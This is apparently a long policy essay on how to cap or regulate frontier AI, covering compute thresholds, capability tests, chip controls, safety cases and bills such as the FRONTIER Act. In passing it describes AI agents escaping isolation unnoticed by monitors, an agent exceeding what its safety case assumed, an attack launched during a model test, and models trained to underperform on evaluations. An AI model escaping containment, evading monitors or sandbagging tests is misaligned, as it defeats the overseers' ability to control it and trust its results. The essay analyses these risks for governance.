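Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so much depends on which side has to prove its case. The asbestos rulings differed widely on this. France did not have to put a number on the danger, while the EPA lost its case partly because it had not properly considered milder rules. Supporters of an AI ban want developers to have to prove that superintelligence is safe, while opponents want the government to have to prove that nothing less than a ban would be enough.

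### Rivals abroad and power at home

Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Sanders's office, collects some of these statements. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

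What such companies would need from the government depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 5 and a race at 2, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each prefers to pause as long as the other does, so they need only a way to check on each other. If racing alone is worth 6, each will race even if the other pauses, and only a penalty greater than 1 will stop them. Hassabis and Amodei describe the first situation, but their statements are weak evidence that their companies are in it, because a company risks nothing by promising to pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

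A national law could solve this problem for American companies but not for foreign ones. If a Chinese developer continued the work, the United States would lose the benefits of advanced AI and might face the same danger a little later. The Trump administration gives high priority to staying ahead of other countries. The bill's sponsors would respond with international agreements and export controls. Chip controls could delay a foreign developer, but only an agreement that other countries could verify would fully answer the objection.

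Other critics object to giving the federal government so much power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, takes the dangers of AI seriously but doubts that Washington could manage them. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025, though it concedes that running a postal service is very different from regulating AI. Its more serious objection is that a department that decides which AI systems may go ahead could favour companies friendly to the president. This applies more to approvals than to a flat ban, because officials can't grant exceptions under a flat ban.

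### What a limit would give up

As with white phosphorus, the loss from a ban on superintelligence depends on how good the alternatives are. AI below the limit would remain available, and some of the most useful scientific AI is small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took far less computation to train than even the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations.

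Opponents think the loss would still be enormous. Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". A system better than any human scientist might cure diseases that people and smaller models can't. If so, more people would die with every year of delay.

A rough calculation can compare the two kinds of loss. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 6 million in 8 billion, or about 1 in 1,300. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by more than about 1 in 130. A pause could easily do that if it bought time for research that made AI noticeably safer, but it would save nobody if researchers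 made no progress or a less careful country took the lead.

A permanent ban is harder to justify this way. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Banning it then saves 800 million lives on average, but also allows 6 million deaths a year that superintelligence could have prevented. After about 133 years, those deaths outnumber the lives saved. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, including those from old age, they would do so after about 13 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk. He still thinks a short pause late in development, before full deployment, may be worthwhile.

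This way of counting leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations, while a delay would only make some of them wait for better medicine. Someone who gives those generations much weight will accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk, but will still want the ban to end if superintelligence becomes safe. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Sanders and Casar bill has no such condition, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift its ban.

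## Can a limit on AI be drawn in the right place and kept there?

A cap on training compute could probably bind the largest American developers for a year or two. After that, increasingly capable models would fit under it unless officials kept lowering the figure, and each cut would bring smaller companies and smaller machines under the rule. A limit defined by what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but nobody has a test that could settle whether a model had crossed it. Either kind of limit also depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are and how they are being used.

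### Why lawmakers count operations

Officials can detect a large training run, count its operations and deny a developer the chips for it. Belfield (2024) adds, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, but the developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. A rule meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model can therefore be based on that size.

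Belfield also compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A government trying to deny someone chips therefore needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

A cap on training compute may not track capability, because developers can use compute well or badly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 standard tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5 at its highest setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The gap is about a normal year of progress by the best models. A cap set between the two training totals would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

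A compute cap can keep developers well away from a danger that nobody can locate exactly, but it can't separate a safe model from a slightly larger dangerous one. Compute is a good guide to capability when the differences are large. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 and is clearly more capable, but a factor of two or three is a poor guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", which seems too harsh where the differences are large. A cap also misses small models built for one dangerous purpose, as Sastry and colleagues warn.

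### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, because their algorithms and data improve. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run of 10^25 operations will produce a model that would take this many operations today:

10^25 × g^t

To hold ability at today's level instead, officials would have to lower the cap to

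10^25 ÷ g^t

| Yearly improvement | What 10^25 operations buy after three years, in today's operations | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 50 times | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^19 |

At threefold improvement, the cap would have to fall to roughly the size of GPT-3's training run. A hundred chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, could finish such a run in about six weeks. At sixfold improvement, they would need less than six days. A cap that at first restrained only a handful of companies would soon have to restrain university departments too.

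The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. If the rate were 50-fold, the cap needed after three years would be about 22 hours of work for one chip, and counting operations would be pointless.

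The estimates vary so much because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and because researchers measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty described earlier, looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the paper was also posted, objected that the result rests mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

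In a hypothetical case, a wasteful developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to reach a level of ability that the best methods of the day could have reached with 5 × 10^24. A year later, a rival reaches the same level with 10^24. The best methods improved fivefold, but the compute actually used fell fortyfold. The reader is right that fivefold is the better measure of progress in algorithms. But if the first model had frightened officials into capping compute just below the amount it used, the rival could still have matched it while staying well under the cap.

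A compute cap may erode more slowly once it is in place. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so part of what looks like steady invention may come from larger training runs. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute leads to better algorithms, so they expect progress to slow if compute growth slows.

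I would not rely on this heavily to rescue a fixed number.

The experiments behind the transformer comparison went no higher than 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the cap. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the progress, and data would keep improving under any cap. A developer with plenty of chips could also run thousands of experiments just under the cap.

A cap that officials revise every year, as H.R. 10538 proposes, works better. Officials could test the best models trained just under the cap and adjust it accordingly, instead of having to forecast three years of progress. But they would have to keep tightening it, and each time more firms would have a reason to object.

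### Ways round the count

Existing thresholds count only the operations used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed them and found that none attaches any duty to inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. Yet extra inference can make a model much more capable without further training. For example, a model that finds a working cyberattack in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the model can check the results.

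One remedy is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in inference would count the same as a tenfold increase in training. But users decide how long to run a released model, so the developer could not know the total in advance, and compute would lose its main practical advantage as a measure. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, has a more workable answer. If dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster of chips, inspectors may already be watching that cluster to prevent forbidden training.

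Developers can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If a modern chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be copied with the same share of compute, the copy would take 6 × 10^24 operations and fit under the cap. The pause in H.R. 10538 would apparently leave released models in use, so developers could still copy them.

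Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. This is a serious problem if those abilities include helping people make weapons. It is less of a problem for a limit meant to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, because a distilled model usually remains weaker than the model it learned from.

### A limit on what a model can do

A capability limit would not erode as algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues' scale gives an idea of how one might work. They model the score on a test as

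score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A legislature could, for example, forbid any model with C above 3. The best models have gained about 0.55 a year, so they would have reached that limit roughly eight months after GPT-5, however much compute they used.

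However, a single number doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by task. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. Ho and colleagues also note that most tests become too easy within years or even months, so officials would have to keep replacing them.

These tests have also never been used on developers who wanted to fail. Companies now advertise high scores, but under a capability cap they would want low ones. They could train a model to do badly on the kinds of questions officials ask, or test it without the tools its customers would use. Inspectors would need enough access to the model to bring out its full abilities.

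The other difficulty is that by the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, its weights already exist. Barnett points out that the weights of the top openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A company could delete a forbidden model but be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. Testing at intervals during training would help, unless the dangerous ability appeared suddenly between two tests.

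### Could anyone apply the legal definitions?

The test in Sanders and Casar's ban is whether an AI exceeds human performance across most domains. To apply it to OpenAI's Astra, someone would have to list the domains and choose which humans to compare Astra with. Suppose an agency chose ten domains and found that a model beat the typical adult in nine, the typical professional in six and the best specialist in two. The model would count as superintelligence and be banned under either of the first two comparisons, but not under the third.

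Astra's abilities are uneven even compared with other AI. It leads on mathematics tests but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. An agency could change its verdict on such a model by counting mathematics as three domains instead of one.

The sponsors' first summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so many modifications are easy in that sense. The House bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, according to The Standard. If read broadly, this restriction might cover any good programming assistant.

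Other official definitions don't settle where to draw the limit. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, so a system that only answered questions might fall outside it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a usage that could include even a spam filter. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI and calls for a proposed new definition within 60 days.

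Supporters can fairly reply that courts already apply vague legal words, such as "reasonable". An agency could publish its tests in advance, and everyone might agree about an extreme case. But American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague, and people could face 20 years in prison under this bill. A definition that works only for extreme cases is also of little use to people who want developers to stop well before one arrives. These are good reasons for the bill to include a compute figure too, even though it is a crude measure.

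### Checking a cap at home

Inside one country, enforcement would start with the data centres. Belfield describes a sequence in which developers notify the government before a large training run, data centres report how much computing power their customers use, and inspectors eventually check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

One proposal would let auditors check the reports without seeing anyone's work. They send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If a secret run is using 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips, challenging 300 at random gives auditors about a 95% chance of reaching at least one chip in that run. The method doesn't cover chips missing from the register.

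Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a national cap looks enforceable for now, but small clusters are the weak point. The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered would need about two years to reach the treaty's cap. After three years of improvement at threefold a year, the same cluster could take about four weeks to match the ability that the cap allows today.

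### Checking a cap abroad

Countries that distrust each other need a way to check compliance in addition to reports. Barnett describes a system in which governments gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new ones from the factory, and let rivals verify that nobody is doing forbidden training. Satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records would help inspectors find hidden sites.

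There is some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But several parts of an AI agreement remain unproven:

- Monitoring devices have to tell training from ordinary use, and they have not advanced far beyond prototypes. Barnett thinks they must withstand attacks by governments. If they can't, countries might have to switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI.
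- Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even if nothing forbidden is happening there.
- Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 chips could together do 10^24 operations in about a week at full speed, although working over the internet would slow them down. Governments could restrict the memory of small clusters or look for suspicious data traffic.

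Algorithmic progress creates a further problem, because inspectors can't count ideas. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research for a limit to last more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. That would be much more intrusive than a rule about chips, and it would fail if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

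Barnett works for the institute that proposed the treaty, so his long list of ways it could fail is more persuasive than it would be from an opponent. He concludes that governments should start tracking chips now. Even someone who doubts that a worldwide cap is needed could accept this, because tracking costs much less than a halt and still lets governments choose a halt later.

### What the chip controls show

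Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can block access to compute. The results are mixed, and much of the weakness has come from the US government's own decisions. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

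At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could do 10^25 operations in a little over three hours. If controls had blocked 99% of them, the remaining 8,800 would have needed only about 13 days. Leaks on this scale could defeat a cap, because a single forbidden run would break it, but they matter less to a government that only wants to keep a rival behind.

Buyers have also found ways round the controls. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule on the practice in November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The department added it to its trade blacklist only on 23 November, after investigators had spent months on the case.

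This evidence comes from half-hearted controls. A government that believed the chips could lead to a catastrophe might refuse to license them at all and hire more investigators. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Barnett would go further and build tamper-resistant location checks into new chips, so that a chip would stop working if its checks were disabled. None of these measures would recover chips that smugglers had already delivered.

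### Would development move abroad?

AI developers might respond to a cap by moving to a country without one, but larger training runs would be harder to move. A thousand chips could do 10^25 operations in about four months, so a run just above the American bill's threshold could take place almost anywhere. Belfield estimated in 2024, however, that a frontier run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

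S. 4214, the data-centre bill, would address this by placing restrictions on AI hardware exported to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Belfield similarly proposes access to chips as a reward for adopting approved rules. Both approaches would work only while the countries that control the chip supply agreed with each other.

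Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But these researchers would have less trouble moving openly to a country that welcomed them.

Foreign competitors could also gain without any developer moving abroad. If a foreign developer were nine months behind and kept the same pace, a one-year American pause would leave it three months ahead. Export controls might slow it enough to preserve the American lead for a while. So the objection is strong against a long national pause but weak against a short one or a limit that the main rivals share.

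### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Critics of a pause also worry that companies might spend it buying chips and improving their algorithms, then use everything at once when it ends. Chips are arriving quickly. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's computing power. A year of shipments at that level would add the equivalent of 8 million H100s, enough to do 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours.

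The size of the jump depends on how much progress continues during the pause. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this multiplies developers' effective compute by 12 each year. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, the first models afterwards could represent a 144-fold increase in one step, with no intermediate models to study.

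But a pause would probably slow the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute doubled each year and algorithms became 50% more efficient each year, the combined gain over two years would be ninefold, less than one ordinary year's progress. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, although they would still want them to serve customers. A moratorium on data centres would limit the build-up of chips more directly than a cap on training. Officials could also raise a cap in steps instead of removing it all at once, so the danger of a jump mainly affects how a pause should end.

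A rush to act before a cap takes effect may be harder to prevent. Developers who expected a cap could hurry to finish their largest training runs first, and Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips for the same reason. Longer notice would let them do more, and the resulting models would still exist after a later ban.

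## How can a limit and a process be combined in one rule?

A rule can cap a danger and also require care below the cap, as radiation law does. It can also forbid an activity until a firm has shown that it can carry it out safely, or until the government has written rules for it. Several of these combinations appear in proposals for AI. They differ mainly in what is allowed until someone makes a decision, and in who has to prove something to change that default.

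### A dose limit with a duty below it

Workers at nuclear plants receive small doses of radiation, which scientists measure in millisieverts. An American plant may not expose a worker to more than 50 millisieverts in a year. International guidelines recommend an average of no more than 20 a year over five years. Most people receive 2 or 3 a year from natural sources.

A plant that stays under the limit must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA. Regulators assume that every dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points, so 50 millisieverts raises it by 1 in 400 and 1 millisievert by 1 in 20,000. A limit alone would let a plant leave its workers at 49 millisieverts even if it could easily protect them better.

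Suppose a repair beside a radioactive pipe would give 20 workers 5 millisieverts each, and lead shielding would cut each dose to 3. The shielding would reduce the workers' combined dose by 40 millisieverts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission values that reduction at roughly $20,000 in its cost-benefit analyses, so the plant should put up the shielding if it costs $10,000 but need not if it costs $200,000.

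The dose limit and the ALARA duty each make up for a weakness in the other. A plant can obey a limit on individual doses by dividing the work among more people. American plants used to hire temporary workers, called "jumpers", for brief jobs in highly radioactive places. If a job involves 200 millisieverts in total, the expected number of cancers is the same whether four workers share the dose or forty do. ALARA gives the plant a reason to reduce the total. But ALARA alone might let a plant expose one specialist heavily because protecting her would cost too much, and the limit prevents that.

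In 1980, workers at an average American nuclear reactor received a combined radiation dose of nearly 8,000 millisieverts. By the late 2010s, the combined dose was well under 1,000. The average worker with a measurable dose was by then receiving about 1 millisievert a year, a fiftieth of the limit, so the limit itself can't explain most of the fall. The requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) probably helped. But plants were also doing a lot of extra work in 1980 after the Three Mile Island accident, and they later had more reliable equipment and shorter shutdowns, which also saved them money.

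The United States is now moving away from this combination. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it, to consider fixed limits instead, and to finish its new rules within 18 months. In January 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, decided to drop ALARA from his department's own rules. Critics of ALARA say that plants spend heavily to avoid doses too small to matter. If the assumption is right, though, raising the average dose of 1,000 workers from 1 millisievert to 10 would eventually cause about one more cancer death for every two years of work.

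### Hours limits that an airline can replace

Aviation rules set a default limit that an airline can get permission to exceed. In the United States, a crew of two airline pilots may fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. To exceed the fixed limits, an airline can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a fatigue risk management system. The airline measures how much its pilots sleep and how alert they are, changes schedules that tire them too much, and must show that its system is at least as safe as the fixed limits. If it loses its approval, the fixed limits apply again.

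Hours are a crude measure of tiredness. A 2019 study for the European regulator found that pilots were often very tired at the end of night duties that complied with the rules.

The best direct comparison covers very long flights with four pilots, who take turns sleeping. Philippa Gander and colleagues (2013) followed 70 pilots on flights of more than 16 hours and on shorter long-haul flights in the same type of aircraft. They slept an average of 3 hours 53 minutes on the longer flights and 3 hours 15 minutes on the shorter ones. They were also less sleepy and reacted faster at the end of the longer flights. A simple cap on hours would have ruled out the flights on which the pilots were more alert.

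This result comes from carefully planned trips in one direction, and it measures alertness rather than accidents. In a 2022 review of fatigue management systems in many industries, Madeline Sprajcer and colleagues screened more than 2,000 records and found few studies that tested a whole system, although some parts had worked. So a good system can match a fixed limit when an airline has studied the route, but nobody has shown that this holds in general.

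The exchange works because sleep and reaction times are easy to measure. A five-minute test on the flight deck helps predict how a pilot will react during landing. AI developers have no equally good test of how a model will behave later.

### A pause on virus experiments

The United States has also stopped an activity while officials worked out a process for it. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch through the air. The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later let ten of them continue.

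An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process. NIH staff would refer risky proposals to a committee in the department, which would weigh their benefits and dangers before NIH funded them.

The pause therefore achieved its purpose, though it took more than three years. The process that followed was hardly used, with only three projects reviewed by the committee by 2021. Critics blamed the referral step, because NIH both wanted to fund the research and decided which proposals the committee would see. Scientists may also have proposed few such experiments, and the number of reviews alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

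The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind at least until then. NIH suspended dozens of projects in July. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. The limit, which a process was supposed to replace, had returned after more than seven years because a new government did not trust the process.

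Both pauses worked mainly through federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could continue. AI developers rely mostly on private money, so a similar pause for them would need a law.

### Approval before training and release

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for regulating frontier AI, would forbid firms to train or release the largest models without permission. The scheme is based on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft.

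A developer that plans to exceed a threshold of training compute first applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and shows that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place. The regulator monitors the training, during which it and the developer list the requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one. One requirement might be that the model gives a beginner no useful help in making a nerve agent, and the experiment might compare beginners who have the model with others who have only a search engine. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document specifying how the developer may release it and which precautions must continue afterwards.

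By default, the model stays unreleased, and the developer has to prove that it is safe. That default is weaker if the developer can release the model when the regulator doesn't respond in time. Congress passed the American drug law of 1938 after a medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The law gave officials 60 days to refuse a new drug, and if they did nothing, the company could sell it. Congress changed this in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and new drugs have needed explicit approval ever since.

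*Certified Safe* points to the success of aircraft certification. As of 2024, American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft engineers understand why wings break and can test one by bending it until it does. The paper lists writing a complete set of requirements for AI and finding reliable experiments to test them among the proposal's main challenges. A developer might also use an unapproved model internally, where it would be harder for the regulator to notice.

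The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had publicly supported this kind of approval. Their support carries some weight because their own models would need approval, but their companies could also afford the process more easily than smaller rivals could.

### Safety cases for training

A regulator that can't write a full list of requirements could instead ask for a safety case, as Britain does for oil platforms, and let the developer choose the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for deploying frontier AI. The earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. OpenAI likewise said in September 2026 that developers should need a safety case before a frontier training run continues.

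A safety case is harder to make for training a model than for running an oil platform. The platform's operator can describe equipment that already exists, while a model in training changes every day. The developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do and show that its isolation and monitoring would be sufficient. The safety case also needs conditions that would invalidate it, such as a test score well above the forecast or any contact with the internet. OpenAI stopped its training that month because an agent had done what its safety case assumed it could not do.

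A safety case for each run does not limit the number of runs. Suppose isolation fails in 1 run out of 50 and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those failures. If the two are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 500, a risk that a regulator might accept. A developer that does 200 such runs in a year has about a 1 in 3 chance of at least one unnoticed escape.

The regulator could fix this by borrowing from radiation law and capping the total risk. With an allowance of about 1% a year, the developer could do five of these runs. If it made its containment ten times as reliable, it could do fifty. This cap would reward the developer for taking care, which a cap on compute does not. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities accurately enough to write them into law, so a regulator setting a cap today would have to count runs or operations instead.

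### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment lets a developer continue until a test finds a particular ability. For example, a developer might promise to keep its model's weights under much tighter security if the model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and to stop work until that security is ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were not good enough. The companies also tested models during training and after release.

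This approach is attractive because the burden falls only on dangerous models. A government doesn't have to decide in advance how many operations are too many, and people who disagree about how soon an ability will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level in cybersecurity slowed the release of Astra, which shows that such a commitment can have some effect.

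Under this kind of rule, the developer can carry on by default. The burden is first on whoever runs the test to find the dangerous ability, and the developer has to prove that its safeguards are adequate only if the test finds it. A weak test therefore helps the developer, whereas under an approval scheme a regulator can reject one. OpenAI took on some of this burden in August 2026, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level.

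A legislature can turn these commitments into a conditional limit by writing the threshold and the consequence into law. Most laws and bills let the developer set the threshold. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to set risk thresholds, publish them, follow them and pay for an independent audit every year. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The government would set minimum requirements for the whole document containing the thresholds, but a developer could still change that document substantially if it published its reasons within 30 days.

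### Power to suspend a developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a limit. Developers could work without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or even internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as a cyberattack by a model acting alone.

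The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order expires after at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

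At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Going to court does not automatically suspend the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that disobeyed the order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

This power is a limit under the definition used here, because the Secretary could stop a developer that had broken no rule, even if no corrective action were available. It also deals with copying better than a simple compute cap. By default, an order covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

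The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Otherwise, the verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This ordinary cost-benefit test is much looser than the British rule for oil platforms. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1 in 10 chance of doing $100 billion in damage.

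Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes outside verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Having too few is a serious weakness if the worst failures come quickly. The bill is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it. As algorithms improve, some dangerous models could therefore fall outside the Secretary's power.

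The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown. It would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The FRONTIER Act's power would cover internal development.

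Officials have already restricted particular models without a law written for the purpose. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, around the start of July 2026, ending a standoff with the company. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, and that procedure would give the developer at least a written reason and a hearing.

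The bill may change substantially. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the suspension power described here is the one in the July bill.

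### A pause until the rules exist

H.R. 10538, the superintelligence bill, would stop work on advanced systems until a new department had its staff and safety rules in place. This resembles the pause on virus experiments. Developers could not end the bill's pause by proving that a model was safe, because at first no one would be in place to assess the proof. The pause would last until the government acted.

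This design's strength is that nobody can build a dangerous system while officials are still hiring staff. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, gives its regulators 180 days to write their main rules and large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks, and training would continue throughout.

| Design | If nobody decides anything | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer may not train or release the model | The developer, that the model meets every requirement |
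| If-then commitment | Work continues | The tester, that the model has a dangerous ability; then the developer, that its safeguards are adequate |
| Power to suspend | Work continues | The government, that a catastrophe is imminent |
| Pause until rules exist | Work stops | Nobody can end it by proof; the government has to finish its rules |

### One model under four rules

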